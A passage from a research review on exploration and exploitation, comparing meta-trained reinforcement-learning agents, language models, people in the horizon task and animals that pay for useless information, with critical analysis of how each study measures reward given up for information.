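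Total reward can't rule this out, although Rentschler and Roberts regard it as the best measure of exploration because they expect agents that don't explore to earn little. In Duan and colleagues' bandit with ten arms, the greedy rule earned more than Thompson sampling over ten pulls. An agent can therefore beat Thompson sampling in a short block without ever giving up expected reward. Rentschler and Roberts compared their agent with a rule that is greedy except for occasional random choices, but not with a purely greedy one.

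The training data also make the result harder to interpret, because they came from random actions and so included plenty of exploration, even though the objective didn't require any. To measure the effect of crediting later reward, researchers could calculate how much immediate reward agents trained with γ at 0 and at 0.9 give up on each pull. If accidental sampling alone explains the exploration, the two should give up similar amounts.

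### Changing how much later attempts count

Jiang and colleagues also used a discount between episodes, but their language-model agents learned from their own attempts. Their method, LaMer, trains Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on series of up to three attempts at the same task. After a failure, the model writes a reflection on what went wrong and can read the reflection and the record of the attempt when it tries again. Training rewards a reflection according to how well the next attempt goes.

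The tasks included Minesweeper, Webshop, Sokoban and ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. In Minesweeper, the agent must open every safe cell on a 6 by 6 board with three hidden mines, and one wrong choice ends the attempt. A failed attempt can therefore reveal something useful for the next one. In Sokoban, the agent pushes two boxes onto targets and can see everything from the start.

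Within three attempts, LaMer's agents led the best single-attempt agents by 19 percentage points in Minesweeper and 14 in Webshop. (The paper's abstract swaps the two figures.) Part of the lead came from having a memory. Given the same memory, the single-attempt agents improved from 55.1% to 60.4% in Minesweeper, but LaMer's agents reached 74.4%. LaMer's agents also did better on two kinds of household chore left out of training, succeeding 81.0% of the time against 58.1% on one and 50.2% against 36.0% on the other.

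The discount, γ, controls how much reward the agent should give up on its first attempt. Let P₁, P₂ and P₃ be the chances of success within one, two and three attempts. Leaving aside a separate discount within each attempt, training maximizes

(1 − γ)P₁ + γ(1 − γ)P₂ + γ²P₃

When γ = 0, only the first attempt counts, and when γ = 1, success on any of the three attempts counts equally. In Minesweeper, LaMer's agents had a first-attempt success rate 7.9 percentage points lower than the single-attempt agents did, but made up for it on later attempts. By this formula, trading first-attempt success for later success is worthwhile when γ is above about 0.36 in Minesweeper and about 0.33 in Webshop. If the single-attempt agents also use the memory, the Minesweeper threshold could be as high as 0.45.

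Jiang and colleagues trained agents at five values of γ from 0.3 to 0.9, a range that spans these thresholds. They mainly discuss success within three attempts, which was highest at intermediate values such as 0.6 in Sokoban and Webshop, and at 0.9 in Minesweeper.

They interpret this as showing that the best balance between exploring and exploiting differs by task. But whatever the task, a perfectly trained agent would be most likely to succeed within three attempts when γ = 1, because training then rewards only success within three attempts. A peak at 0.6 must therefore come from how well training works at different discounts rather than from the value of the information. The success rate on the first attempt is a better measure of how much immediate reward the agent gives up, and it should fall as γ rises.

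Results with a second model make the early sacrifice look less general. When Jiang and colleagues repeated the experiment with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, LaMer's agents also did better on the first attempt, solving 47.7% of Minesweeper boards compared with 39.1% for the single-attempt agents. LaMer's agents may have learned to gather information without losing early success, or training on series of attempts may have worked better for that model.

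Improvement over several attempts also doesn't prove that an agent uses what it finds out. If all boards were equally hard, an agent with no memory and a 44.1% chance of success on each attempt would solve about 83% of them within three attempts, more than the 74.4% that LaMer's agents solved. Boards vary in difficulty, and the single-attempt agents gained only 3 points from two more tries, but those agents also varied their moves less. Some of LaMer's gain could therefore come from trying different moves at random.

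The researchers could test this by erasing the trained agent's memory before its second attempt. They did vary what the memory contained, training new agents each time. Minesweeper success was 69.5% with only the records of earlier attempts and 80.5% with only the reflections, so the contents mattered. The difference was larger in Sokoban, at 34.8% and 56.4%. Sokoban has nothing hidden to discover, so the reflections there must have improved the agents' planning rather than provided information about an unknown task.

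*MAGE* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shifted the emphasis further towards the last episode. It rewards each episode for its improvement over the previous one. Without discounting, the rewards over three episodes would add up to the result of the last, because an early success would add 1 to its own episode's reward and subtract 1 from the next. But *MAGE* keeps a discount of 0.6 between episodes, so an early success still has a net weight of 0.4 in training, and an agent that gives one up to explore loses some reward.

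In Sokoban, Yang and colleagues' agent began at 40.6% and reached 77.3%, compared with 68.8% for LaMer in the same tests. They take the low first score as confirmation that the agent probes before it exploits. But the whole puzzle is visible, so the agent has little to probe for, and the low score might only mean that training put less weight on first attempts. Minesweeper would be a better test. If the agent gives up early success to locate the mines, its first score should fall as training puts more weight on later attempts, but not if the researchers move the mines between attempts.

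## The horizon task in people

Few researchers have varied the horizon for a single trained agent, but psychologists have done this with people for more than a decade. In the horizon task, a person plays many short games with two slot machines. Each game allows either one free choice or six, and the player knows which before choosing. *Humans use directed and random exploration to solve the explore-exploit dilemma* (Wilson, Geana and colleagues, 2014) introduced the task and concluded that people control both how strongly they seek information and how variable their choices are.

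### Four instructed choices

Each machine gives points that vary around its own average, with a standard deviation of 8. One machine averages 40 or 60 points, and the other machine's average is higher or lower by 4, 8, 12, 20 or 30 points. The averages stay the same within a game and change between games, so each game is a new task.

The experimenter dictates the first four choices in every game. In equal games, the player tries each machine twice, while in unequal games, the player tries one machine once and the other three times. The player then makes one free choice in a short game (horizon 1) or six in a long game (horizon 6). What the player learns from the first free choice can therefore guide five later choices in a long game but none in a short game.

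Researchers mainly analyse the first free choice, because up to that point short and long games provide the same kind of evidence.

| Game | What researchers count on the first free choice | Name for a rise from short to long games |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal (one and three) | choices of the machine seen once | directed exploration |
| Equal (two and two) | choices of the machine with the lower average so far | random exploration |

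Some people like or dislike uncertain options regardless of what they could learn from them, and some choose more erratically than others. *The effect of atomoxetine on random and directed exploration in humans* points out that comparing long games with a baseline of short ones controls for both tendencies.

### Why players can't choose freely from the start

When people choose freely, the machine they know less about usually looks worse, even if the machines are equally good. Suppose both average 50 points, and the player tries each once and then picks the one that paid more. The higher of the two first payouts is 54.5 on average and the lower is 45.5. The third payout averages 50, which brings the chosen machine's average down to about 52.3. The machine tried only once therefore looks nearly 7 points worse by chance.

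Players may avoid the machine they have seen less because it looks worse, not because they dislike uncertainty. Instructed choices solve this problem because the experimenter decides, before any payouts appear, which machine the player will see only once. That machine is then as likely to look better as worse. The problem returns after the first free choice, when players influence what they learn.

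### Reading a price from the choices

The standard model predicts how likely a player is to choose machine a over machine b:

P(a) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ΔR + αΔI + B) / η))

ΔR is a's average payout so far minus b's. ΔI is 1 if the player has seen a once and b three times, −1 in the opposite case, and 0 in an equal game. B is any preference for the left or right machine. Researchers estimate the other two numbers, α and η, from a player's choices. The *information bonus*, α, is how many points the extra information is worth to the player. A higher *decision noise*, η, means that the difference in value influences the choice less.

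Suppose a player has an information bonus of 6 points, decision noise of 5 and no preference for either side. If the machine seen once has averaged 6 points less than the other, the bonus cancels the difference, and the player chooses each machine half the time. The player chooses the machine seen once 77% of the time if the averages are equal, and 31% of the time if its average is 10 points lower. The bonus therefore measures how much immediate reward the player will give up for the more informative machine.

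Decision noise also reduces the player's reward. In an equal game with a difference of 10 points, a player with decision noise of 5 chooses the worse-looking machine 12% of the time and gives up 1.2 points on average. With noise of 10, the player chooses it 27% of the time and gives up 2.7 points on average.

These amounts are measured in observed averages, which differ slightly from expected rewards. A single payout of 60 is weaker evidence of a good machine than three payouts that average 60. A player who knows how the machines vary between games should expect about 58 points from the machine seen once and 59 from the machine seen three times. When both have averaged 40, the player should expect slightly more from the machine seen once. These differences roughly cancel over many games, and they are the same in short and long games.

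By a rough calculation, the information bonus should be around 4 points in a long game and zero in a short one. One more payout would typically shift the average of the machine seen once by 5.7 points, compared with 2.3 for the machine seen three times, so a payout from the machine seen once is more likely to change which machine looks better. A player who considers only the next result should accept about 3.9 points less from this more informative machine when five choices follow, about 1.3 less when one follows, and no less when none follow.

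### Both measures rise in long games

Later experiments have reproduced both original findings. In *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions*, Wang and Wilson (2026) tested 65 people, who played an average of more than 150 games each. In long games, players more often chose the machine they had seen once, an average increase of 6.9 standard errors. In long equal games, they more often chose the machine with the lower average, an increase of 8.0 standard errors. The fitted information bonus and decision noise also rose.

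*Random Exploration is Random* (Luo, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) combined data from earlier studies in which 1,392 people aged 10 to 74 played 169,376 games. The information bonus rose by 15.7 standard errors from short to long games. Decision noise rose by 15.0 standard errors in equal games and 12.3 in unequal ones.

The sample is large enough to leave little doubt about the average effects, but they are modest compared with the differences between people. The average rise in the bonus is about 0.4 standard deviations of the individual changes. If those changes follow a bell curve, the estimated bonus did not rise in about a third of players. Some of the variation in these changes must be measurement error, because each estimate of a player's bonus comes from only about 30 games.

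The combined data are also less independent than the number of studies suggests. About four-fifths of the players took part in Tucson, Arizona, and Robert Wilson, who introduced the task, is an author of both 2026 papers.

### How much of the noise is random

Decision noise is the variation in choices that the model fails to predict. If a player followed a rule that the model leaves out, such as choosing the machine that gave the highest single payout, the resulting choices would appear as noise.

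To look for such rules, Wang and Wilson showed players the same four instructed choices and payouts twice, several minutes apart, without telling them about the repeat. A player who follows a fixed rule based on what the machines have paid should make the same free choice both times. If the noise is independent each time, a player who chooses the lower-paying machine in 30% of such games should make different choices in 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 42% of pairs.

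The players' inconsistency was between these two predictions, and it was higher in long games. The researchers estimated that what players saw determined at least 14% of the variability, so up to 86% could be random. Both parts increased with the horizon, roughly in proportion to each other.

Luo and colleagues instead trained neural networks to predict each player's first free choice. If players follow complicated rules in long games, a flexible network should learn some of those rules and predict choices in long games almost as well as in short ones. The researchers tried several kinds of network, and the table shows their average accuracy on games held out of training.

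| Information given to the networks | Accuracy in short games | Accuracy in long games |
|---|---|---|
| Current game | 81.1% | 73.1% |
| Current game and player's identity | 81.9% | 75.9% |
| Each player's first game only | 82.8% | 75.3% |
| Current and earlier games | 78.4% | 73.0% |

Long games were harder to predict in every case. When given only the current game, the networks did no better than the simple choice model, which scored 80.7% on short games and 73.2% on long ones. Adding information about who was playing improved predictions somewhat, mostly in long games, so some of the apparent noise came from stable differences between people.

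The result for first games would be especially useful because first-time players have had no chance to form a habit suited to the task. But only about 140 of the 1,392 first games were left for the final test, roughly 70 of each length, so a gap of 7.5 percentage points could easily arise by chance. The paper's narrow error ranges measure differences between networks and don't include the uncertainty from having so few games.

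The test of earlier games is also limited because the networks carried forward only the instructed choices and their payouts, not the players' free choices. The networks could therefore have missed a player's habit of repeating or alternating free choices.

Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the remaining unpredictability may not be truly random. It could depend on where players were looking, how alert they were or whether they were bored. The networks had no data on any of these.

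### What happens as a long game runs out

If players vary their choices to explore, those choices should become more predictable as a long game nears its end. Luo and colleagues found this pattern over the six free choices, although even the last was harder to predict than the single free choice in a short game.

This is weaker evidence than the comparison of first choices, because players also learn as they go. By the sixth free choice, a player has seen nine payouts and usually has a clearer idea of which machine is better, so the choices would become more predictable even if the player's decision noise stayed the same.

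The last choice was harder to predict, but that doesn't show that players were still exploring either. The network predicted all six choices from the four instructed ones, without data on later payouts. If a player switched machines because of a disappointing payout, the switch would have been hard for the network to predict, even if it was the greedy choice.

### Noise that depends on the horizon

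The horizon task shows that both directed and random exploration may or may not depend on how useful the information will be, so whether exploration is directed or random does not determine whether it is purposeful.

| Behaviour on the first free choice | About the same in short and long games | More common in long games |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the machine seen once | general liking for uncertainty | seeking information for later use |
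| Choosing the machine with the lower average | slips or inattention | noise that depends on the horizon |

Choices become noisier when there is more time to use information, so something in the player responds to the number of choices left. A constant tendency to make mistakes wouldn't produce this pattern, and neither would ordinary Thompson sampling, which ignores the horizon.

But players' sensitivity to the horizon doesn't prove that they gain useful information by giving up reward. In an equal game, one more payout from either machine is equally likely to change which one looks better. The extra noise in long equal games leads players to choose the machine with the lower average more often, so they lose points without gaining any additional information. Wang and Wilson accordingly describe always choosing the higher average as the optimal strategy in equal games.

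People's more variable choices in long equal games may still come from a rule that is useful in general. Choosing more variably when there is time to learn is easier than working out the value of information, and it can stop a person from settling too early on a mediocre option. In some situations, such as equal games, this rule would give up reward and gain nothing. A test for instrumental information-seeking therefore has to vary what a choice reveals as well as the horizon. The horizon task does this by including unequal games, where the information bonus measures how much reward players give up to choose the machine that reveals more.

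### Other reasons for the noise to rise

Players might choose more variably in long games for reasons unrelated to exploration. The first free choice is the only one in a short game but one of six in a long game, so players may take less care over it in long games. They may also pay less attention to the instructed choices when they know they will see more payouts later. Averbeck (2015), in *Theory of Choice in Bandit, Information Sampling and Foraging Tasks*, warns that a noise setting in a standard learning model can't be used to tell exploration from errors in choosing, and that poor learning can look like exploration.

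Long games that hide the payouts from free choices until the end could separate these explanations. Players would still make six choices, but the first would reveal nothing they could use in the other five, so the information bonus should fall to its level in short games. If noise stayed as high as in ordinary long games, carelessness or inattention would explain it better than exploration.

Some evidence suggests that the bonus and the noise depend on different processes. *A causal role for right frontopolar cortex* reports that magnetic stimulation of a region at the front of the brain affected directed exploration but not random exploration. *Temporal discounting correlates with directed exploration but not with random exploration* reports that only directed exploration was related to how much people discount delayed rewards. This relationship makes sense if players seek information for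 its later benefits, since someone who cares less about later rewards has less reason to give up points now.

Age also affects directed and random exploration differently. In data from Somerville and colleagues (2017), reanalysed by Binz and Schulz (2022) in *Modeling Human Exploration Through Resource-Rational Reinforcement Learning*, the horizon's effect on directed exploration grows during adolescence, while its effect on random exploration stays about the same. *The dynamics of explore-exploit decisions suggest a threshold mechanism* examines why random exploration is weaker in older adults and points to the decision threshold, the amount of evidence a person gathers before choosing. The horizon could also affect random exploration through this threshold, if people settle for less evidence when they have more choices ahead.

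A person who explores no more in long games than in short ones may still be judging the value of information correctly. Information is worth less to someone who will forget it or use it badly, as it was to the untrained networks in Norman and Clune's bandit. If players know they are unreliable, they may be right to give up fewer points for information than an ideal player would.

Studies with other tasks have not consistently found that people favour uncertain options. *Multiple and subject-specific roles of uncertainty in reward-guided decision-making* describes findings that range from seeking uncertainty to avoiding it, and reports that individuals vary in the same way. If half the players would give up 5 points to try the uncertain machine and the other half would give up 5 to avoid it, the average bonus would be zero, even though uncertainty affected every player's choices. The same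 study found that people also rely on simple habits, such as repeating their last choice, or staying after a good result and switching after a bad one. Uncertainty changed how much they relied on these habits.

Individual differences in exploration seem to carry over between tasks. *Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks* compared the horizon task with two other bandits and found common measures of exploration, but these were not related to people's scores on personality and psychiatric questionnaires. The differences may therefore be real without reflecting a broader trait such as curiosity, and a player's information bonus is best interpreted as how much reward that person will give up for information in this kind of game.

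## The same measurements on meta-trained networks

Psychologists' tests of exploration need only a record of choices, so researchers can apply them to trained networks as well as to people. Binz and Schulz did this in 2022 with bandit experiments designed for people, including the horizon task. Their networks learned only from reward.

### Limiting the information in the weights

Binz and Schulz started from Duan and colleagues' RL². They suspected that people explore about as well as their limited mental resources allow. To model this, they limited how much information the network's weights could hold:

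maximize E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H], subject to KL(q(W) ‖ p(W)) ≤ C

W stands for the weights. Training learns a normal distribution for each weight instead of a single value, and the network draws its weights from these distributions, q. The starting distribution, p, is the same for every task. The KL divergence measures how far q has moved from p, and C is the maximum divergence allowed.

This divergence is the network's *description length*, the amount of information that someone who already knows p would need to reproduce the weights precisely enough for the network to work. As a simplified example, suppose p spreads a weight evenly over some range, and the network works as long as the weight lies in one particular eighth of it. Specifying that eighth takes log 8 ≈ 2.08 nats, or 3 bits. A weight that could lie anywhere in the range without affecting the reward takes no information to specify.

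The loosest limit was 10,000 nats, or about 14,400 bits. With 128 recurrent units, the network had roughly 50,000 weights, so even this limit allowed only about 0.3 bits per weight. Under a tight limit, most weights are so imprecise that the network can do only simple calculations.

The limit doesn't change the cumulative-reward objective, but a network with few bits may fail to explore because it can't keep track of what it has learned, even when the information would be worth more than the reward given up.

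### Gershman's regression

To describe how the networks explored, Binz and Schulz used a regression that the psychologist Samuel Gershman introduced in 2018. For each arm, the researcher first calculates what an ideal learner would believe after the same pulls. This belief consists of an estimated average reward and a standard deviation, which shows how uncertain the estimate is. The regression then predicts the choice:

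P(arm 1) = Φ(w₁V + w₂RU + w₃V/TU)

V is arm 1's estimated reward minus arm 2's. RU, the relative uncertainty, is arm 1's standard deviation minus arm 2's. TU, the total uncertainty, is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard deviations. Φ turns its input into a probability, so that 0 becomes 50%, 1 becomes 84% and −1 becomes 16%.

| Coefficient | What a high value means | Strategy it indicates |
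|---|---|---|
| w₁ | choices follow the difference in value, with the same noise throughout | noisy choice by value (Boltzmann exploration) |
| w₂ | choices favour the more uncertain arm | directed exploration, as in UCB |
| w₃ | choices follow the difference in value more closely as uncertainty falls | random exploration, as in Thompson sampling |

Thompson sampling corresponds exactly to the regression with w₃ at 1 and the other two coefficients at 0. It draws a value for each arm, and the difference between the draws has mean V and standard deviation TU, so it chooses arm 1 with probability Φ(V/TU).

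In the bandit that Binz and Schulz describe, the arms' averages come from a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 10, and individual rewards vary around their arm's average with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose an agent pulls arm 2 first and gets 5 points. An ideal learner would then estimate arm 2's average at 4.95, with a standard deviation of about 1. Its estimate for arm 1 would still be 0, with a standard deviation of 10. So V is −4.95, RU is about 9 and TU is about 10.05. Pulling arm 1 next would give up 4.95 points of expected immediate reward.

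| Strategy | w₁ | w₂ | w₃ | Sum | Chance of pulling arm 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy choice by value | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | −0.99 | 16% |
| Value plus a preference for uncertainty | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.81 | 79% |
| Thompson sampling | 0 | 0 | 1 | −0.49 | 31% |

When w₃ is near zero, the ratio of w₂ to w₁ shows how much reward the agent will give up for each unit of uncertainty. The agent in the second row would accept 1 point less for each extra point of standard deviation. People come close to this rate. Tomov, Truong and colleagues (2020), in *Dissociable neural correlates of uncertainty underlie different exploration strategies*, fitted the regression to 31 people and estimated w₁ at 0.166, w₂ at 0.175 and w₃ at 0.005.

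But the regression does not account for how many pulls remain. In the example, knowing arm 1's result would add about 2 points to each later pull, so trying it is worthwhile only if at least three more pulls follow, yet the regression predicts the same choice whether eight follow or none. A positive w₂ therefore shows that an agent favours uncertain arms, but not that it does so to use the information. Fitting w₂ separately for each pull would show whether the preference disappears by the last pull.

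### From noisy choices to something like Thompson sampling

Binz and Schulz trained networks with limits from 1 to 10,000 nats on this bandit, with ten pulls per lifetime, then fitted the regression to the networks' choices.

| Description length | How the networks chose |
|---|---|
| 1 to 100 nats | by value, with a lot of noise (average coefficient 0.15) |
| 100 to 1,000 nats | increasingly like Thompson sampling, with a small influence of value alone (0.19) |
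| 1,000 to 10,000 nats | still more like Thompson sampling, with a small preference for uncertain arms (0.23) |

Noisy choice by value requires only a running average for each arm. The other strategies also require a measure of uncertainty, which a network can use only if it has enough bits to calculate it.

A high w₃ doesn't show that a network draws random samples, as Thompson sampling does. An optimal agent sometimes chooses the arm with the lower estimate early on, when it is uncertain about the arms, and follows the estimates more closely later. The regression could register this as Thompson sampling even if the agent's choices involved no randomness. That could explain why the networks resemble Thompson sampling, which ignores the horizon, even though more bits should bring them closer to the Bayes-optimal policy, which takes it into account.

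Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, show how a fitted coefficient can mislead. They simulated three standard bandit algorithms and fitted a similar model to the choices. The exploration coefficients matched the algorithms' designs reasonably well, but all three algorithms also appeared to have a habit of repeating their last choice, although none contains such a rule. They repeated choices because the arm that looked best usually still looked best after another pull.

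A different bandit would separate the strategies more cleanly. Gershman and Greshake Tzovaras, in *Dopaminergic genes are associated with both directed and random exploration*, told 116 people whether each arm was safe, always giving the same reward, or risky, giving variable rewards. Swapping which arm is risky changes only the relative uncertainty, while replacing two safe arms with two risky ones changes only the total uncertainty. People tended to choose the risky arm when only one was risky, and their choices followed the difference in value less closely when both were risky. Binz and Schulz used a bandit without these labels, in which an agent's earlier choices determine how uncertain each arm is.

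### How well the networks fit people's choices

Binz and Schulz also tested whether their networks could predict the choices of 44 people in Gershman's data, each of whom played 20 games of ten pulls. For each person, they fitted a description length and an error rate, the share of choices made completely at random. They compared the models by the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which is lower for models that predict better and higher for those with more fitted parameters.

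The limited networks scored 5562.63 and the regression scored 6158.91. The limited networks were the best model for 32 of the 44 people. RL² without a limit fitted less well than the limited networks, so the advantage came from matching each person to a network of a suitable size.

The limited networks predicted people's choices consistently better than the regression, but only slightly. They gave the choice a person made a probability of about 74.9% (geometric mean), compared with 73.3% for the regression. The BIC gap of 596 points makes the difference look larger. By the paper's formula, about 233 of those points arise because the regression has three fitted parameters per person and the network model has two. The rest come from better predictions, added up over 8,800 choices.

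The networks may also have trained on a slightly different task from the one people played. Binz and Schulz give the standard deviation of single rewards as 1, but Zhang and colleagues, who used data from the same source, give a variance of 10, which is a standard deviation of about 3.2. If people faced the noisier rewards, the networks had learned to give a single reward more weight than people should have.

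A good fit also doesn't show why a person gave up reward. The model can explain why someone chose the worse-looking arm in three ways: the network explored, its imprecise weights led to a mistake, or a random error occurred. The arm is chosen for the information it provides only when the network explores.

Another of Binz and Schulz's experiments shows how a network's mistakes can look like a willingness to lose reward. In the Iowa Gambling Task, a player makes 100 choices among four arms. Two arms always give 100 points but sometimes also take points away, 125 per choice on average, for an average net loss of 25. The other two give 50 points and take away 25 on average, for an average net gain of 25.

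Networks with many bits learned to choose the arms that gain points overall. Networks with few bits mostly chose the arms that lose points overall, as do patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. Binz and Schulz suggest that a network with few bits estimates the constant gain and neglects the irregular loss. A researcher would calculate that such a network gives up 50 points per choice, but the choice may be greedy according to the network's own estimates.

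### One network in short and long games

For the horizon task, Binz and Schulz trained networks with limits from 100 to 10,000 nats on the same distribution of games that people had played. Each network received an extra binary input indicating whether the game had one free choice or six. They also gave the networks the four instructed choices and their payouts, but trained them only on the free choices. They then counted the same first choices that psychologists count in people.

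| Effect on the network's first free choice | Directed exploration (machine seen once) | Random exploration (machine with the lower average) |
|---|---|---|
| Long games compared with short ones | rise, F = 56.50, η² = 0.20 | rise, F = 6.80, η² = 0.03 |
| Growth of that rise with description length | yes, F = 17.48, η² = 0.06 | no, F = 0.02 |

The η² values give the share of the variation in choices that each effect accounts for. The horizon accounted for a fifth of the variation in directed exploration, and networks with more bits responded to it more strongly.

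This is the most direct evidence that a network trained only on reward can adjust its exploration to the horizon. Lange and Sprekeler trained separate networks for each lifetime length, so each could have learned one fixed amount of exploration. Here, a network with the same weights chose the more informative machine more often when it had five later choices to use the result.

The network probably gave up reward when it chose the machine seen once more often in long games. If it chose greedily in short games, it would already pick that machine whenever the machine looked better. It could pick it more often in long games only by also choosing it when it looked worse. Binz and Schulz did not report how many points the networks gave up. Fitting the choice model that psychologists use for people would show whether the networks' information bonus was near the 4 or so points that a good player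 should give up for information in a long game, and near zero in a short one.

The networks needed some form of horizon input, because short and long games would otherwise look identical before the first free choice. But since the input has only two values, a network needs to learn only two rules, such as "in long games, favour the machine seen once" and "in short games, take the higher average", and doesn't have to estimate the value of the information.

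A harder test would be to train a network on games with one, two, six and ten free choices, give it the exact number each time, and then test it on games with four. If it had learned a general relationship between the number of choices and the information bonus, its bonus for four should fall between those for two and six. Researchers could also keep the number of choices the same and give the network information about how far apart the two machines' averages are likely to be. If the averages are always close, finding the better machine gains little, so the network should give up fewer points for information.

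The rise in random exploration is harder to explain as information-seeking. Binz and Schulz write that the networks made more exploratory choices of both kinds when this was beneficial, but in equal games, choosing the machine with the lower average loses reward without revealing more. The rise may occur because training corrects this mistake less reliably in long games. The mistake loses the same number of points in long and short games, but total reward varies more over six choices than over one, so the loss is harder to detect. If so, training on reward alone can produce noise that increases with the horizon without helping the network explore, and a similar increase in people would not necessarily be purposeful either.

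### Do more bits resemble growing up?

Binz and Schulz compared the networks with data from *Charting the expansion of strategic exploratory behavior during adolescence* (Somerville, Sasse and colleagues, 2017), in which 149 people aged 12 to 28 played the horizon task. In that study, exploration is "strategic" if it is more common in long games than in short ones. Strategic directed exploration increased during adolescence and stayed level into early adulthood, while strategic random exploration did not increase during adolescence.

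Networks with more bits differed from those with fewer in the same way, but description length affected strategic directed exploration only about half as much as age did. Binz and Schulz suspected that people expect noisier payouts than the task gives, which would make exploring more worthwhile. When they retrained the networks with 50% more noise, the effect grew but remained smaller than in people. People also chose the machine with the lower average more often than the networks did, in both short and long games.

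The change with age could also have an explanation other than more capacity. Somerville and colleagues report that the difference arose partly because adolescents valued immediate reward more than new information. A network with plenty of bits would behave similarly if its training heavily discounted later rewards, since information would then be worth less to it. Researchers could test this by training networks without a limit on bits at several discount rates. If strategic directed exploration also rose as the discount weakened, while random exploration stayed level, researchers could not tell from the pattern in adolescents which explanation was right.

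The networks didn't develop as adolescents do, either. Each was fully trained separately, under its own limit on description length, and none gained bits as it learned. In their later review, Binz and colleagues distinguish between using meta-learning to study how people get better at learning and using it to build learning algorithms to compare with people. This comparison fits the second use. It shows that a limit on description length can produce the pattern, but not that young people explore less in long games because of such a limit.

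### Networks trained on human choices

No later study seems to have run the horizon task on a network trained only on reward. The closest is by Rentschler and Roberts, but their blocks of tasks ended at random, so the agent never knew how many choices remained. Other recent networks have learned the task by predicting people's choices. In *Random Exploration is Random*, such networks scored between 0.31 and 0.39 on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction, compared with 0.22 for the standard choice model. Because these networks learned from people's choices, their results can't show whether reward alone teaches an agent to respond to the horizon.

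A network can also predict such choices without being able to produce the same behaviour itself. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) tested Centaur, a language model fine-tuned on human data from 160 experiments, including the horizon task. When Centaur saw a person's earlier choices and payouts, it predicted the next choice about as well as a model designed for such tasks. When it played by itself, seeing only its own choices and their results, the horizon had no clear effect on its choices. Its choices also didn't improve over a long game as much as people's do.

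Namazova and colleagues explain the difference with a bandit in which the better arm changes halfway through. A model that repeats the previous choice will predict a person's choices well, because people rarely switch arms. If the same model plays by itself, it may never switch. Binz and Schulz's comparison with Gershman's data has the same weakness, because it also predicts each choice from a person's own history. Their horizon-task result doesn't have this weakness, because the networks made the free choices themselves.

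### Language models on the same bandits

Zhang and colleagues gave Gershman's two-armed bandit to several language models without training them on it. They modelled an arm's appeal as the sum of its estimated reward, a bonus for uncertainty and a bonus for having been the last choice. GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 chose more randomly than people and showed less directed exploration. Asking them to think aloud first made their choices less random and increased their directed exploration, which in DeepSeek-V3 then exceeded that of people. o3-mini, a model trained to reason before answering, also showed more directed exploration than people at its high thinking setting. All of these models date from 2024 or 2025, so the results may not apply to current ones.

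The language models did worse on a four-armed bandit whose average rewards drifted over 300 pulls. Even with more thinking, they did not explore uncertain arms as effectively as people. On this bandit, people were estimated to accept roughly 0.9 points less expected reward for each extra point of standard deviation, but about 5.4 points less to repeat their last choice. Repeating a choice usually reveals less than trying a less familiar arm, so giving up expected reward can reflect habit and does not by itself show that someone wants information.

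Zhang and colleagues did not vary the horizon, so the rise in directed exploration with more thinking could reflect a general preference for uncertain arms. The earlier study of GPT-3 used the horizon task and, according to Zhang and colleagues, also found limited directed exploration. Running the task on a current model, with and without thinking, would show whether thinking raises the information bonus only in long games or in short ones too.

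## Paying for information that cannot be used

Monkeys, mice and people will give up reward for information that can't help them earn anything later, and some artificial agents do much the same. An observer who looked only at the lost reward could mistake this behavior for instrumental information-seeking.

In a 2009 study, monkeys received information they could not use, and they gave up no reward to get it. When Wang and colleagues introduced the eleven-armed bandit, they wrote that humans and animals also sacrifice immediate reward to gain information, and mistakenly cited this study as an example.

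### Monkeys that want to know early

In *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal preference for advance information about upcoming rewards*, Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka (2009) let two macaques choose between two coloured targets on a screen. A few seconds after either choice, the monkey received a large or a small amount of water, with equal probability. Choosing one colour brought up a symbol that showed which amount was coming, while choosing the other brought up one of the same symbols at random.

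One monkey chose the informative colour about 80% of the time, and the other almost always chose it. For the second monkey, the large reward was 0.88 ml and the small one 0.04 ml. It could expect 0.46 ml whichever colour it chose, so it gave up no reward to get the information.

Because early news might have helped the monkeys prepare to drink, a second version of the experiment always showed an informative symbol 1.5 seconds before the water. The monkeys chose only whether to find out even earlier. They still preferred to find out earlier, and when the researchers swapped the meanings of the colours, the monkeys changed their choices to match. Dopamine neurons that became more active when the monkeys expected more water also became more active when the monkeys expected information.

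In 2015, Blanchard, Hayden and Bromberg-Martin had monkeys choose between two gambles for water or juice, one of which revealed its result at once. According to the University of Rochester, the monkeys chose that gamble even when it offered up to 25% less, although the drink arrived no sooner. *The modulation of savouring by prediction error and its effects on choice* treats this willingness to give up reward as a separate and more striking finding than the 2009 preference.

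### What mice, birds and people give up

Bussell, Badman and colleagues (2023), in *Representations of information value in mouse orbitofrontal cortex during information seeking*, trained thirsty mice to enter one of two ports. Each port gave water on a quarter of visits, after a ten-second wait. Smells at one port revealed whether water was coming, while those at the other revealed nothing. The mice chose the informative port 68% of the time in this early report, and 78% in the version published in July 2026, as Thau (2026) reports in *Wouldn’t you like to know?*

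The researchers then varied the amount of water at the informative port. They estimated that the mice valued the information at 4 to 6 microlitres of water, more than half of what the mice could expect to receive.

The information may have had some use, though. Mice that smelled the odour for "no water" usually left the port instead of waiting, which didn't bring them more water but may have spared them some effort or discomfort. Bussell and colleagues found no strong correlation between how often mice left and how much they preferred the informative port, so this is unlikely to explain the whole preference. Still, researchers can call information useless only after considering everything the animal might gain from it.

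Birds accept even larger losses. *To know or not to know?* (Ajuwon, Monteiro and colleagues, 2024), a review of such experiments, reports that pigeons and starlings choose the informative option even when it is five times less profitable. Goldfish showed no preference for it.

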